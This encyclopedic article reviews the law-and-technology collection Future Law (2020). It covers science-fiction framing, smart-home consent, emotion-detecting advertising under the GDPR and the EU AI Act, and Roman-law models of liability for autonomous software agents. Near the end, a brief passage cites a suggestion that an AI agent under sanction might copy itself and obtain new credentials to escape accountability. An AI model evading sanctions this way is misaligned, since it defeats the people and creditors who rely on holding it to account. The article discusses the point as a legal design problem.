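# Future Law: Emerging Technology, Regulation and Ethics (2020), edited by Lilian Edwards, Burkhard Schafer and Edina Harbinja

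## What is Future Law, why does it use science fiction, and how was it received?

*Future Law: Emerging Technology, Regulation and Ethics* (2020) is a collection of thirteen chapters on how law copes with new technology. Its subjects include smart homes, software that infers people's feelings, driverless cars and programs that imitate the dead. The contributors come from universities, legal practice and the technology industry, and many of them explain a legal problem through a film, a television series or a fairy tale. The editors defend this approach in the introduction as a serious way to think about law.

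Three legal scholars edited the book. Lilian Edwards, a professor at Newcastle University when it came out, works on internet law. Burkhard Schafer, professor of computational legal theory at the University of Edinburgh, studies how far computers can capture legal reasoning. Edina Harbinja, of Aston University, works on post-mortem privacy, a person's interest in controlling their personal data, reputation and identity after death.

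Edinburgh University Press published the hardback on 12 March 2020, an online edition that September, and a 408-page paperback, *Future Law* (2021), on 14 December 2021. The writing began well before. The University of Nottingham's repository dates Lachlan Urquhart's *White noise from the white goods?* (2016), a draft of his chapter on smart homes, to 2016 and marks it as submitted. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on the use of personal data, began to apply only in May 2018. Urquhart changed his subtitle before publication and may have changed much else, but some of the law in the book was not yet settled when its contributors were writing about it.

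After the introduction, the book has twelve chapters in four parts. The first and largest part covers privacy and security. Paul Bernal uses Disney princesses to explain privacy, Urquhart covers the smart home, Damian Clifford writes about emotion and consumer choice, and Miranda Mowbray discusses the ethics of big data. Alana Maurushat and Rob Hamper describe the markets for software security flaws, recasting the Star Wars bounty hunter Boba Fett as a bug hunter. The second part concerns life and death. Andelka Phillips examines the online contracts that come with personal genetic tests, Schafer asks what AI might do to inheritance law, and Edwards and Harbinja discuss rights over digital copies of the dead.

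The third part has two chapters on autonomous technology. Andrew Katz and Michaela MacDonald compare software agents with slaves in Roman law, and Catherine Easton surveys the rules for autonomous vehicles. The last part is about copyright. Andres Guadamuz compares how copyright laws treat transformative uses, in which someone makes a new work out of an old one. Melissa de Zwart writes about re-photography on Instagram, where people make new art from other people's pictures.

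### Gikii

The book grew out of Gikii, a European conference on law, technology and popular culture that has met every year since 2006. Its name combines "geek" with LII, for the Legal Information Institutes that put legal materials online. Edwards and Guadamuz organised the first meeting, in Edinburgh, where speakers discussed surveillance in the Harry Potter novels, property in virtual worlds and how to avoid open-source killer robots. On Gikii's own page, Schafer described it as "Like a normal conference, only without all the boring papers". Adriaan de Groot, who gave the killer robot talk, thought speakers had to present a serious legal point as something "weird and wacky", and said he had failed because he did not do law.

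By 2007 the organisers were announcing a "Geek law book", which appeared thirteen years later. Its contributors had long practice in the style by the time it was published, and seven of the fifteen appear on the 2008 programme, the Oxford Internet Institute's *GikIII Workshop*. Some chapters started as talks. Guadamuz (2014), in *GIKII Conference Report*, lists Mowbray on Darth Vader and big data, and Bernal returning to Disney princesses with *Frozen*. That year's meeting had 30 papers and 65 people, with no parallel sessions, so everyone could hear every paper. Guadamuz also noticed that people talked little about copyright and a lot about privacy, which he attributed to the decline of file sharing as an issue and to Edward Snowden's disclosures about state surveillance. The book also covers privacy much more than copyright.

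### The argument from fiction

The ten-page introduction, *The Future's Already Here* (Edwards, Schafer and Harbinja, 2020), takes its title from a line usually credited to the novelist William Gibson, that the future is already here but unevenly distributed. It starts with the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), a resolution adopted in February 2017 that asked the European Commission to propose laws on robots. The resolution's first recital, or stated reason, mentions Frankenstein's creature, Pygmalion's statue that came to life, the clay servant of Prague legend known as the Golem, and the robots of the Czech writer Karel Čapek. Parliament observed that people have long fantasised about intelligent machines and have mostly given them human features.

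The recital shows that the drafters had these stories in mind when they turned to robots, but not that the stories helped them write better rules. The editors nonetheless take it as confirmation that Gikii was right to bring law and popular culture together. In SCL's *A Call to Regulate Frankenstein* (2017), a note for technology lawyers, an unimpressed writer could not tell "whether the 19th or the 21st century has inspired the legislator".

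The editors then describe two roles for fiction. First, it expresses a society's enthusiasm and unease about technology, and so shapes demand for regulation. If people fear a machine because of what they have seen on screen, they will want rules for it, and politicians will hear them. Second, fiction lets lawyers imagine how a society under new laws might look. In a story, readers can watch people live under a rule, or look for a way round it, before any legislature passes it.

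The first claim is about cause and effect and could be true even if every robot film were nonsense, but the second is about usefulness and is true only if the stories are good enough to reason with.

There is some evidence for the first claim, but its quality is uneven. Parliament's legal affairs committee commissioned a French legal scholar, Nevejans (2016), to assess the draft resolution. In *European Civil Law Rules in Robotics*, she contrasted Western fear of artificial creatures, which she traced to tales like that of the Golem, with the friendlier view in Japan, where the comic-book robot Astro Boy became a hero after the Second World War. She gave this as the reason South Korea considered laws for robots early. The link between a Japanese comic and South Korean law is weak, and she did little to support it. Still, she and the editors agree that the stories a public knows affect what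 it will accept from its lawmakers.

### Asimov's Three Laws as a test

The editors' main example for the second claim is Isaac Asimov, who introduced his Three Laws of Robotics in the 1942 story "Runaround". The First Law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, let one come to harm. The Second Law requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the First. The Third Law requires it to protect its own existence unless doing so conflicts with either of the other two.

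Edwards and colleagues write that scholars have used Asimov's laws of robotics to explore the limits of legal formalism, by which they mean turning legal rules into code that a computer can run. The laws seem ideal for this because there are only three, they are ranked by priority, and the robot is built to follow them. They still fail in "Runaround", where an engineer on Mercury casually tells an expensive robot to fetch selenium from a pool where something could destroy it. The Second Law, obedience, ranks above the Third, self-preservation, but its force depends on how firmly the order is given. This order was weak, and the robot's makers had strengthened its Third Law because it cost so much, so the two laws balance at a certain distance from the pool and the robot runs in circles. One of the men has to risk his life to bring the First Law, which protects humans, into play.

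The wording is also a problem. In *Principles of Robotics*, Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2016), including Edwards, ask how a robot could know every way a human might come to harm, or obey every order, when people themselves get confused about what instructions mean. A programmer has to define "harm" beforehand or leave the machine to interpret it, whereas a judge can work out what it covers case by case.

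The other use of Asimov is as a model of compliance by design, in which the technology itself prevents the breach. The editors' examples are content filters and digital rights management, the locks that stop people copying films or e-books. Both work without a court or the police. An Asimov robot is the extreme case, since it cannot choose to disobey. Compliance by design is attractive because it is certain, but it gives nobody the chance to argue for an exception. A copy lock stops the pirate and also the teacher whose copying the law allows. Laurence Diver took up this problem in a 2021 book in Edinburgh University Press's *Future Law* series, which also includes the collection. He argues that the rules in software, like laws, need certain formal qualities to be acceptable in a democracy.

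Lawmakers have taken Asimov more literally. The editors mention South Korea's Robots Charter, and the European Parliament included the Three Laws in its own resolution. Parliament declared that the laws must be regarded as addressed to the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can convert them into machine code. Nevejans had advised against this. She pointed out that Asimov wrote the laws as a literary device, kept them vague to make the plots more interesting, and meant them as rules for robots, not people. The draft she reviewed also tied the laws to the day when robots might become self-aware. Parliament removed that clause but kept the reference to Asimov's laws.

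Edwards had made a sounder version of Parliament's argument seven years earlier. In September 2010 she joined a robotics retreat that two British research councils had organised, and reported on it under her blogging name, Pangloss (2010), in *Edwards' Three Laws for Roboticists*. She wrote that robots could not understand or reason with commands in ordinary language, but the people who design, buy and use them could. Laws should therefore bind roboticists, an idea she credited to the engineer Alan Winfield. Language models now act on written instructions, though not always reliably, so her claim about robots is out of date, as is Parliament's remark about machine code. Her conclusion does not depend on that claim, because being able to read a rule does not make a machine someone a victim can sue. Boden and colleagues, who turned the retreat's work into five principles, hold that a robot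 is a tool and that some human being is always legally responsible for it.

### Do the stories mislead lawmakers?

In the same post, Pangloss stated the main objection to the method of the book she would later edit. She complained that science fiction comes with a "baggage" of humanlike robots, while real robots are mostly things like vacuum cleaners and factory machines. Other critics, including Richards and Smart (2016), have built on this. In *How Should the Law Think About Robots?*, they argue that lawyers understand new technology through metaphors, and that a wrong metaphor for robots could have disastrous results. They most want to get rid of the idea that robots are "just like people" and that a humanoid robot differs meaningfully from any other, which they call the Android Fallacy.

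The standard example is legal personality, the capacity to hold rights and duties in one's own name, which living people and companies have. When Parliament's draft raised the possibility of making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", Nevejans blamed the idea on a fanciful picture of robots from novels and cinema. Fictional ideas of a human-level mind in a humanoid body still distort much of the debate, according to *I, Robot?* (2024), a chapter on legal personality for robots.

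A related worry is that dramatic dangers draw attention away from more mundane ones. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, a 2018 report with a Cambridge research centre, describes how this could happen. Policymakers may respond to stories that resonate with the public, or believe the stories themselves. They may then spend time regulating something that needs no rules, or stifle a useful technology, while bias in automated decisions and the loss of privacy get less attention because they are harder to turn into gripping stories. This is more a plausible mechanism than a finding, since the report draws on four workshops with over 150 experts and its compilers did not set out to review the research systematically.

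The European Parliament's 2017 resolution offers some support to each side. Straight after mentioning Frankenstein and other monsters, it cites sales figures (robot sales rose 29% in 2014), and the fiction did not crowd out practical matters, since much of the text concerns product liability, jobs and care for the elderly. But Parliament listed "at least a minor physical support" among the features of a "smart robot", which excludes a program that scores loan applicants. The resolution addresses automated decisions elsewhere, but the public register it proposed was for robots. Fiction may not be the reason for this focus, since a committee on robotics will naturally define robots.

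A defender of the book can answer that lawmakers will have the stories in mind whether or not lawyers discuss them. The Royal Society itself considered it neither possible nor desirable to control public narratives, and recommended a wider range of them. It also suggested that researchers use an implausible story as a hook and then explain what is wrong with it. The group behind the 2010 principles had already done this. They thought it impossible to discuss the governance of robots without Asimov, so they began with his laws and ended by rejecting them. A British standard on robot ethics later incorporated the resulting principles. To explain that users should be able to find out what a machine really is, the group used the curtain from *The Wizard of Oz*.

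The choice of stories also matters. Only two of the book's twelve main chapters concern autonomous machines, and those two cover software agents and vehicles. Using a princess or a Sith lord to illustrate a data protection problem is unlikely to make anyone expect a robot uprising.

In *Jurisprudence of the Future*, Green, Travis and Tranter (2022) make the larger claim that law needs more creative thinking, and that science fiction supplies it in a form that people outside universities enjoy. They recall a 1902 lecture in which H. G. Wells contrasted this kind of thinking, which attacks the established order, with the lawyer's habit of always looking back to precedent. They are advocates introducing a set of essays on the theme, and they cite no statute that improved because its drafters had read novels. The 2010 principles are the nearest thing to a test, and even there the gain was modest.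 They suggest that fiction has helped lawyers explain themselves more than it has helped them make law. When a reader objected that existing law could already do the work, Pangloss agreed that her three rules contained nothing new for lawyers. She meant them as a blueprint for designers and a reassurance to the public.

### Reception

Searches found no law journal reviews of the whole volume, though some may exist. The Tecnológico de Costa Rica and Laguna University in the Philippines list the book in their library catalogues, so it has some reach beyond Britain, but this does not show that anyone teaches from it.

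The only review that turned up is a blog post of about 450 words by Terence Eden, from December 2021. In *Book Review*, Eden rates the collection "Great" and calls it a brilliant introduction to how technology and law shape each other. He especially liked the Disney chapter as an opening. He admits that it sounds daft but says it works, and he imagines someone asking Snow White's magic mirror for its lawful basis, the legal ground that the GDPR requires for any use of personal data. He also praised the material on wills and privacy after death.

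Eden complained that some essays had only a thin connection to geek culture, and he found the Boba Fett one weird. Others were too "lawyer-y" for him, and he skipped large chunks about sub-clauses of the GDPR and old court cases. His skipping is informative because he is close to the reader that Gikii's style should win over, and even he did not read all the case law after the princesses had drawn him into the book.

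## What does the book say about software that watches, profiles and persuades people?

*Future Law* discusses algorithmic governance mainly in four chapters of its first part, by Paul Bernal, Lachlan Urquhart, Miranda Mowbray and Damian Clifford. The term, which appears in none of the book's chapter titles, covers both the use of software to sort, steer or decide about people and the rules that constrain such use.

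A smart speaker brings their subjects together. Suppose one in a shared kitchen plays ad-funded music, and a tenant asks it for a song in a slow, flat voice. Software classes her as sad, and the next advertisement is for a takeaway or a loan instead of car insurance. Companies have at least considered this. *Human-First, Please* (Bakir, Laffer and McStay, 2023) examined Amazon and Spotify patents for profiling users' emotions from biometric signals to tailor services and advertisements. A patent shows that a company thought an idea worth protecting, but the company may never build the product.

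### Princesses and the magic mirror

In *Privacy and Identity through the Eyes of Disney Princesses* (2020), Bernal argues that the stories of the eleven official princesses in Disney's franchise as of July 2018 each raise an issue of privacy or identity that matters just as much online. He thinks this is because privacy is a lasting concern that appears in old and new tales alike, not because of coincidence or Disney's planning. He is responding to people who dismiss privacy as a modern indulgence, less serious than security or economic prosperity.

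The films support his point about identity. Aurora grows up under another name so that the fairy who cursed her cannot find her, and Mulan can join the army only by passing as a man. Eden's example of automated profiling is the magic mirror in *Snow White*, which ranks women by beauty. Snow White does not know about the ranking and cannot challenge it, and when she goes into hiding, the mirror reveals where she is. The tenant in the kitchen is in a similar position, because she asked for a song and does not know that software also assessed her mood.

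The princesses are less useful for deciding how much protection people need. They hide from enemies who want to kill them or lock them up, and almost anyone would agree that they should have privacy for that. It is harder to decide whether a company may guess that someone is sad and use that guess to sell her a pizza.

### The connected home

Much of data protection law relies on notice and consent, in which a company tells people what it will do with their data and they agree. Consent is one of several legal grounds for using data, and in the EU it must be freely given, specific and informed. Connected devices make each of these conditions hard to meet.

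In the preprint of his chapter, Urquhart reports interviews with thirteen leading UK experts in spring 2016. Six were lawyers, with an average of 14 years' experience, and seven were technologists, with an average of 32. The interviews lasted 44 minutes on average, and he sorted the transcripts by theme. The published chapter may differ from the preprint. It has a new introduction, in which Urquhart says he will look at smart homes in science fiction literature and film.

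The experts described several ways in which consent fails:

- **Interfaces:** A specialist in digital identity traced a line from web browsers to smartphones to devices that sit in the background. At each step the user sees less and controls less, until the device collects data with no interface at all. A privacy consultant thought companies could send the notice to a phone, but they would then have to know whose phone it was.
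- **Pressure:** The head of a law firm doubted that consent is free when someone has paid £250 for a smart thermostat and must accept new terms or stop using it.
- **Other people:** A fitness band with one user and one account is simple. A building full of cameras and sensors collects data about many people, and visitors to a home may never see a privacy policy.
- **Unknown recipients:** People have a right to see and correct their data, but they cannot use it against a company they have never heard of.

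All four apply in the kitchen. If a flatmate set up the speaker and accepted its terms, the tenant has not agreed to anything. The manufacturer, the music service, the advertising network and the supplier of the emotion software may each use the recording for their own purposes. One of the lawyers expected it to be hard to work out which companies in such a chain are data controllers, the legal term for those that decide why and how to use the data.

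Control over the data may not be enough either, because companies can infer things that people never told them. Urquhart cites an example from a Cambridge policy report, in which a person's food purchases, combined with the times they leave the house, might reveal their religion. The head of the law firm imagined a health insurer that hands out fitness trackers and charges customers more if they sit in a chair all day, and also if they play rugby, because they will hurt themselves.

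Urquhart cites a 2016 study by 25 data protection regulators that gives broader evidence for the complaint about notice. The regulators found that 59% of connected devices came without an adequate explanation of how they collected, used and disclosed personal information, and 72% came without an explanation of how to delete it.

As a remedy, he examines privacy by design, which means building data protection into a product from the start. Article 25 of the GDPR makes this a legal duty. Controllers must adopt suitable technical and organisational safeguards when they plan the processing and while they carry it out, taking into account the available technology, the cost and the risks to people. By default, they may process only the data they need for each specific purpose. A careful designer might make the speaker recognise commands without sending recordings anywhere, delete the audio at once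 and leave mood detection off until somebody turns it on.

However, the duty binds only controllers. The GDPR's preamble says just that the makers of products "should be encouraged" to consider data protection. Urquhart thinks the definitions are broad enough to reach many designers, but a firm that builds a speaker and never handles the data could reasonably disagree. He also gives the maximum fine as €20 million or 4% of global turnover, which is the GDPR's higher tier, but the limit for breaking Article 25 is half that.

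The lawyers liked privacy by design because it exposes problems early. The technologists were less sure what it was. One doubted that industry understood the phrase, and a professor of interaction design no longer knew what people meant by privacy. A legal academic warned against replacing legal protections and balances with technical measures, an approach that had worked badly with copy locks. Money was another obstacle. A security consultant said that start-ups put off fixing security until version 2, when the design decisions in version 1 have made it too late. A lawyer who met founders in start-up incubators found that they had barely enough money to keep going and were thinking about investors.

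Urquhart did not interview householders, and interviews with thirteen senior people in one country, two years before the GDPR applied, cannot show how common these problems are. But one chief technology officer said that anyone who told him to minimise his data was trying to restrict a business model, and better guidance would not remove that conflict. If a company makes its money by matching a smart speaker's advertisements to people's moods, its designers cannot treat mood detection as an oversight to correct, so someone has to decide that the company should not detect moods.

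### A code for the analysts

The analysts could decide this themselves. Mowbray's *Big Data Ethics* (2020) is about a voluntary code of practice intended for teams of data scientists who use dedicated tools to investigate data about hundreds of thousands of people or more. She introduces the code through the actor David Prowse, who played both Darth Vader and the Green Cross Man, a figure who taught British children to cross the road in 1970s safety films. She wants to make big data less like Vader and more like the Green Cross Man. The code came out of work on ethical guidelines with several teams in high technology, health care, marketing and government.

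Mowbray explains how she came to develop the rules before she sets them out. She did the work while employed at a US multinational, which was one of the organisations involved, and she says the opinions are her own. Her position had advantages, because people inside a company know what its analysts do, and a company is more likely to follow a code it helped to write. But a company is also unlikely to accept a rule against something it sells. Mowbray's disclosure lets readers allow for this conflict of interest but does not remove it.

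She cites Krista Bondy and colleagues' survey of 390 corporate codes of conduct. The companies' most common voluntary motives were to guide behaviour, to protect their reputation and the trust of others, to have one framework across a global network, and to help with various forms of compliance. A code can help a company's reputation even if it doesn't change what its staff do.

A child who ignores the Green Cross Code may be hit by a car, so she has a strong reason to follow it, but an analyst who ignores a data code puts other people at risk and needs some other motive to comply. Outside enforcement might supply one. According to *How big tech designs its own rules of ethics to avoid scrutiny*, by a lawyer writing in The Conversation, the conduct rules for Australian solicitors work because they are specific and come with oversight, consequences and independent enforcement. A company can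 write specific rules for itself, but it cannot enforce them independently. *Making sense of data ethics* is more favourable to such initiatives, saying that they complement the GDPR without replacing it and may lead to new laws and engineering standards.

In the speaker example, a code could matter most when a team is about to train the software on recordings from thousands of homes. An analyst who objects would have a written rule to show her manager, which is better than having only her own misgivings. The code would do less once the product is on sale, because no analyst picks the tenant's advertisement and a competitor with no code can offer advertisers the same service.

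### Emotion and the rational consumer

Companies already build advertising profiles by tracking what people do online to work out their preferences and biases. Emotion detection software adds an estimate of how someone feels at that moment, which it infers from signals such as face, voice, text or behaviour. A company can then choose its advertisement, and adapt its service or interface, to suit that feeling.

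Clifford's *Citizen-consumers in a Personalised Galaxy* (2020) complicates the obvious objection that persuading people through their emotions bypasses their reason. It begins with Yoda's warning in *Star Wars* that fear leads to anger, hate and suffering. Clifford compares Jedi teaching with Stoicism, the ancient philosophy that distrusted disturbing passions but approved of benevolence, joy and caution. He then questions whether anyone can separate emotion from reason in practice, and whether it would be wise to try. Emotions play a large part in decisions, as advertisers know, and they are sometimes a good guide. For example, fear of missing the rent is a sound reason not to buy new shoes.

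Clifford's chapter is listed in his university's records as closed until the end of 2099, but his doctoral thesis on the same subject, *The Legal Limits to the Monetisation of Online Emotions* (2019), is open. It examines the consequences for EU law. Consumer law judges advertising by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably well informed and attentive. Data protection law makes a similar assumption when it relies on informed consent. Clifford calls this assumed rationality a "functional fiction", meaning that the law can work with it even though it does not describe people accurately. He argues that emotional AI undermines it further.

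This makes it hard to say what is wrong with the speaker's advertisement. If feelings are part of ordinary decisions, appealing to them isn't enough to make an advertisement manipulative. Otherwise, charities' pictures of hungry children would be manipulative too. The imbalance of knowledge is a better candidate, because the company behind the speaker chooses when to advertise to the tenant using information she doesn't know it has, while a billboard shows everyone the same picture.

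Clifford wants lawmakers to discuss which commercial uses of emotional AI they should prohibit, and he proposes a way to ban them in advance by combining data protection and consumer law. He does not oppose the technology itself, and he finds nothing wrong with the aims of some uses, such as health care and road safety. He also admits that deciding what counts as manipulation requires help from other disciplines. This leaves a large gap in his proposal, because companies need to know what a ban prohibits.

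Existing data protection law may not give data about emotions special protection. The GDPR specially protects biometric data only when a company uses it to identify someone uniquely, and software can judge that a voice sounds sad without working out whose it is. A finding that suggests depression might count as health data, which also has special protection, but a passing low mood probably would not. McStay, who drew on more than 100 interviews about emotion detection, notes that developers often claim not to identify people. The maker of a smart speaker linked to a household account could hardly claim that.

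### The EU AI Act in late 2026

The EU has since banned some uses of emotional AI. Its AI Act became law in 2024 and applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are established, as the text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) confirms. Five of the Act's rules are relevant to the speaker. The dates are from the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline its research service updated in October 2026.

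| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's decisions and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on exploiting vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation, with a similar harm test | 2 February 2025 |
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons | 2 February 2025 |
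| Duty to inform people exposed to emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk systems, which include emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |

The last date is new. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law of 8 July, postponed the high-risk duties from August 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. The same law banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images without consent. Those bans took effect on 2 December 2026 and do not concern emotion or advertising. The transparency duties went ahead on time, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains.

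The manipulation ban comes closest to what Clifford wanted, but it probably does not stop the speaker. An advertisement for a takeaway is unlikely to cause significant harm. Repeated offers of expensive loans to someone in debt might, and they could also count as exploiting their economic situation. The Act does not list sadness as a vulnerability, and its preamble says that lawful common advertising practices are not in themselves manipulative. Companies that break a ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, a bigger penalty than any voluntary code could impose. But regulators must show in each case that the advertisement distorted a decision and that significant harm was at least likely.

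The Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a voice or a face. They apply if the speaker analyses the tenant's tone, but not if it relies on her words or a week of break-up songs, even though the advertiser receives the same label and can use it in the same way. The ban on inferring emotions does not help her in either case, because it covers workplaces and education and she is at home.

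For a speaker that does analyse tone, the duty to inform partly meets Urquhart's concerns. According to *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, an introductory note to the Act, this duty falls on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must inform everyone exposed to the system, so flatmates and guests count as well as the account holder. The company still has to reach them through a device that may have no screen. Telling people also helps only if they can act on what they learn, and Clifford questions this assumption about rational consumers. Under the GDPR, the tenant can object to the use of her data for direct marketing, and the company must then stop, but she first has to find out which company holds her profile.

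Clifford and the legislators also have different concerns. In the Act's preamble, the legislators justify the ban at work and in education partly by doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Clifford's chapter does not examine whether the software is accurate. More accurate software would reduce the legislators' doubts but worsen the problem he describes, because a company that reads moods correctly can exploit them more easily.

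From December 2027, the high-risk duties will require companies that develop emotion recognition systems to manage risks and provide for human oversight before selling the systems. These duties resemble privacy by design, and they cover developers whom Article 25 of the GDPR may not. Urquhart's experts complained that nobody had explained what good design meant for particular products, and their complaint still applies. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems had been published.

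The Act encourages voluntary codes of conduct for systems that are not high-risk, so Mowbray's approach still has a place in the law. A speaker that guesses moods from playlists falls into this group. Unless its advertisements meet the harm test, the tenant's protection comes from the GDPR, general consumer law and any code the company has adopted.

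## Who should answer for a machine that acts on its own?

An autonomous agent is software that makes decisions or deals for someone without asking them to approve each step. A smart speaker can tempt a tenant to buy a takeaway, but she still decides whether to order it. An autonomous agent could order it for her, and its owner may neither choose nor foresee what it does. Part III of *Future Law* is about who should pay when such a deal goes wrong or a machine hurts someone. Andrew Katz, a technology lawyer and former programmer, and Michaela MacDonald of Queen Mary University of London write about contracts, while Catherine Easton writes about driverless cars.

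Katz and MacDonald (2020), in *Autonomous Intelligent Agents and the Roman Law of Slavery*, look for an answer in how Roman law treated slaves who ran businesses. Katz had already published the idea in an SCL article, *Intelligent Agents and Internet Commerce in Ancient Rome* (2008), and returned to it in his 2019 slides, *AI Licensing and Contracts*, where he also announced the chapter. Most of the reasoning is in the article, though the later vocabulary appears in the slides. The published chapter may differ from both.

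### Why not make the owner pay for everything?

Katz imagines an agent that starts paying far too much because of a programming error. The sellers might claim the inflated prices from the owner, who might reply that the sellers should have noticed the agent was behaving strangely. Katz thinks holding the owner responsible for everything works well when one person controls an agent that does one job within set limits, such as eBay's automatic bidding. It works less well when agents have more freedom and trade with each other, because the owner's risk then has no obvious limit.

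One existing solution is a "walled garden", in which everyone signs a framework agreement before any software trades. The slides give energy markets and financial trading as examples. The agreement settles who owes what, but only those who sign it can take part. Katz points out that the number of possible deals grows roughly with the square of the number of traders. Ten traders can form 45 pairs and a hundred can form 4,950, so a small group misses many possible deals.

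### From the slave's fund to a digital one

Roman law treated a slave as a thing without legal personality, so he could not own property or be sued. Yet slaves worked as shopkeepers, bankers and estate managers. According to the article, a master originally took the benefit of a slave's contract without its burdens, so it was unwise to sell a slave anything on credit.

The peculium, a fund that a master let a slave manage, made such deals safer. It could include money, goods and even other slaves. Legally it still belonged to the master, but in practice people treated it as the slave's, and slaves commonly used it to buy their freedom. An unpaid trader could sue the master for up to the value of the fund at the time of judgment, even if the master had forbidden the deal. This limited the master's losses while giving the trader something to claim against. Katz sees much the same reasoning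 behind nineteenth-century limited companies.

Both the article and the slides compare the slave with software, which also has no rights or duties but can make deals that affect its owner. The slides call this the "electronic slave" metaphor and describe a "digital peculium" as a set of liability rules for agents in commerce, built on an authenticated identity and an insurance scheme. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, credits the term "digital peculium" to the legal scholar Ugo Pagallo.

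Only the article explains how the scheme might run. An owner could register an agent with a trusted service, which would record who owns it, how large its fund is and how much of the fund earlier deals might use up. A bank or insurer would guarantee the fund. It would probably want a deposit for the full amount at first, but could replace part of the deposit with cover for an annual fee once it understood the risk. Registration would be voluntary, but the owner of an unregistered agent would probably be strictly liable for whatever it did, without any proof of fault. Katz would lift the cap for fraud, and for dangerous goods that kill or injure someone. The agent would not become a legal person, and its income would belong to its owner.

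The fund was only part of the Roman system. Heine and Quintavalla, in *Bridging the accountability gap of artificial intelligence*, describe six remedies that Roman magistrates introduced over time for people who dealt with slaves. Three made the master liable in full. They applied if he had put the slave in charge of a ship, or of a shop or other business, and the deal fell within that job, or if he had specifically ordered the deal or later approved it. The other three limited his liability. A creditor could claim against the fund, or claim whatever benefit the master had gained. If the master knew about the slave's trading, the creditor could also make him share the fund's trading stock with everyone the slave owed.

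This narrows the case for a cap, because people often give software an order or a defined job. Someone who tells an agent to book a particular flight is like a Roman master who ordered the deal and so had to pay in full. The cap suits an agent that has a budget and decides for itself how to spend it.

### A £14,000 order

Suppose a café owner gives an agent a £10,000 fund and leaves it to buy equipment. The agent orders coffee machines for £14,000. The seller delivers them and nobody pays. The owner has plenty of other money.

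| Status of the agent | Whom the seller sues | What the seller can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Mere tool | The owner | £14,000 |
| Agent with a digital peculium | The owner, up to the value of the fund | £10,000, less anything set aside for earlier deals |
| Electronic person | The agent | £10,000 if the agent owns the fund, nothing if it owns nothing |

Courts have tended to treat software as a tool. The Digital Bytes newsletter *Rome's 2000-year-old answer to AI liability* gives two examples. In *Quoine v B2C2*, algorithms traded cryptocurrency at a fallback price after a platform failed, and Singapore's Court of Appeal treated the programs as mechanisms that their human operators had chosen. In *Moffatt v Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's wrong information about bereavement fares. The café owner would probably owe the full price, unless the seller should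 have realised the order was a mistake.

With a digital peculium, the seller could lose £4,000. If earlier orders had already committed £3,000 of the fund, the seller would recover only £7,000. But the register would have shown this before the sale, so the seller could have refused the order or asked the owner for a guarantee. If the owner keeps the machines, she gets £14,000 worth of equipment for £10,000. The Roman rule about benefits would then let the seller claim more than the fund holds. Katz describes that rule but does not list it among his modern exceptions, and the scheme would be unfair without it.

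The last row of the table comes from a clause in the European Parliament's 2017 resolution on robots, which Pagallo (2018) quotes in *Vital, Sophia, and Co*. Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most sophisticated autonomous robots "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The clause did not specify what such a person would own. Pagallo also finds it unclear whether Parliament meant full legal personality or only a way to hold robots to account in business.

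Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, calls the arrangement "an empty formality" if the electronic person owns nothing. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality* (2020), he had considered paying victims from a central fund, but thought this would be closer to compulsory insurance and would make legal personality unnecessary. For the seller of the coffee machines, the money behind the agent matters more than its legal status.

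### Can owners underfund their agents?

An owner who can limit her losses to a fund has a reason to keep the fund small. Katz notes a similar problem in a footnote on Rome, where he could not say what stopped a master from taking the money back before judgment, or how a trader knew the size of the fund and who else had a claim on it. His register is meant to address this by showing the balance, and his outside insurer by holding the money where the owner cannot reach it.

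They make a small fund visible, but Katz sets no minimum. He wants the market to price the risk. This could work between businesses whose software checks the register before every sale. It is less convincing when a private seller doesn't know the register exists.

Owners might also lend money to their own agents and then compete with other creditors. Suppose the fund holds £10,000 and the café owner says the agent owes her £6,000. Under the ordinary Roman claim against the fund, masters first deducted what they were owed, which would leave £4,000 for the seller. But a master who knew about the trading had to share the fund with other creditors in proportion to their claims. Under that rule, the claims would total £20,000 and each creditor would get half of what they were owed, so the seller would receive £7,000 and the owner £3,000. A modern scheme would need some version of this sharing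 rule.

Software raises a problem that the Romans did not have. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) note in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* that an agent under sanction might copy itself and get new credentials, much as a failed company's owners start again under another name. A fund protects creditors only if each agent has a lasting identity that its owner cannot easily replace.

Limited companies raise many of these problems too. Lawmakers accept them because limited liability encourages investment, and courts can sometimes make the people behind a company pay if they abuse it. Chesterman would allow companies for AI systems if needed, provided that any limit on liability is transparent and follows the rules that bind other companies. This is close to Katz's proposal, but it has more safeguards and does not draw on Roman law.

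### Is slavery a bad model?

The philosopher David Gunkel objects to the slavery model itself in a 2023 chapter on why robots should not be slaves. In the abstract, which barnoldlaw (2023) reproduces, he describes Roman slaves as something between a thing and a person. He calls proposals to put robots in the same position "Slavery 2.0" and says they create more and worse problems than they solve. Chesterman, naming Katz and Pagallo in particular, doubts that laws about slavery are the best support for their case.

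The objection is partly moral, since it is ugly to recommend a legal device that helped slave owners trade. It is also conceptual. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) treats the vague status of slaves as a historical threat to the coherence of legal systems. Slaves were also people with desires, so a slave who hoped to buy his freedom had a reason to look after the fund. Katz admits that it is hard to see how this could apply to software.

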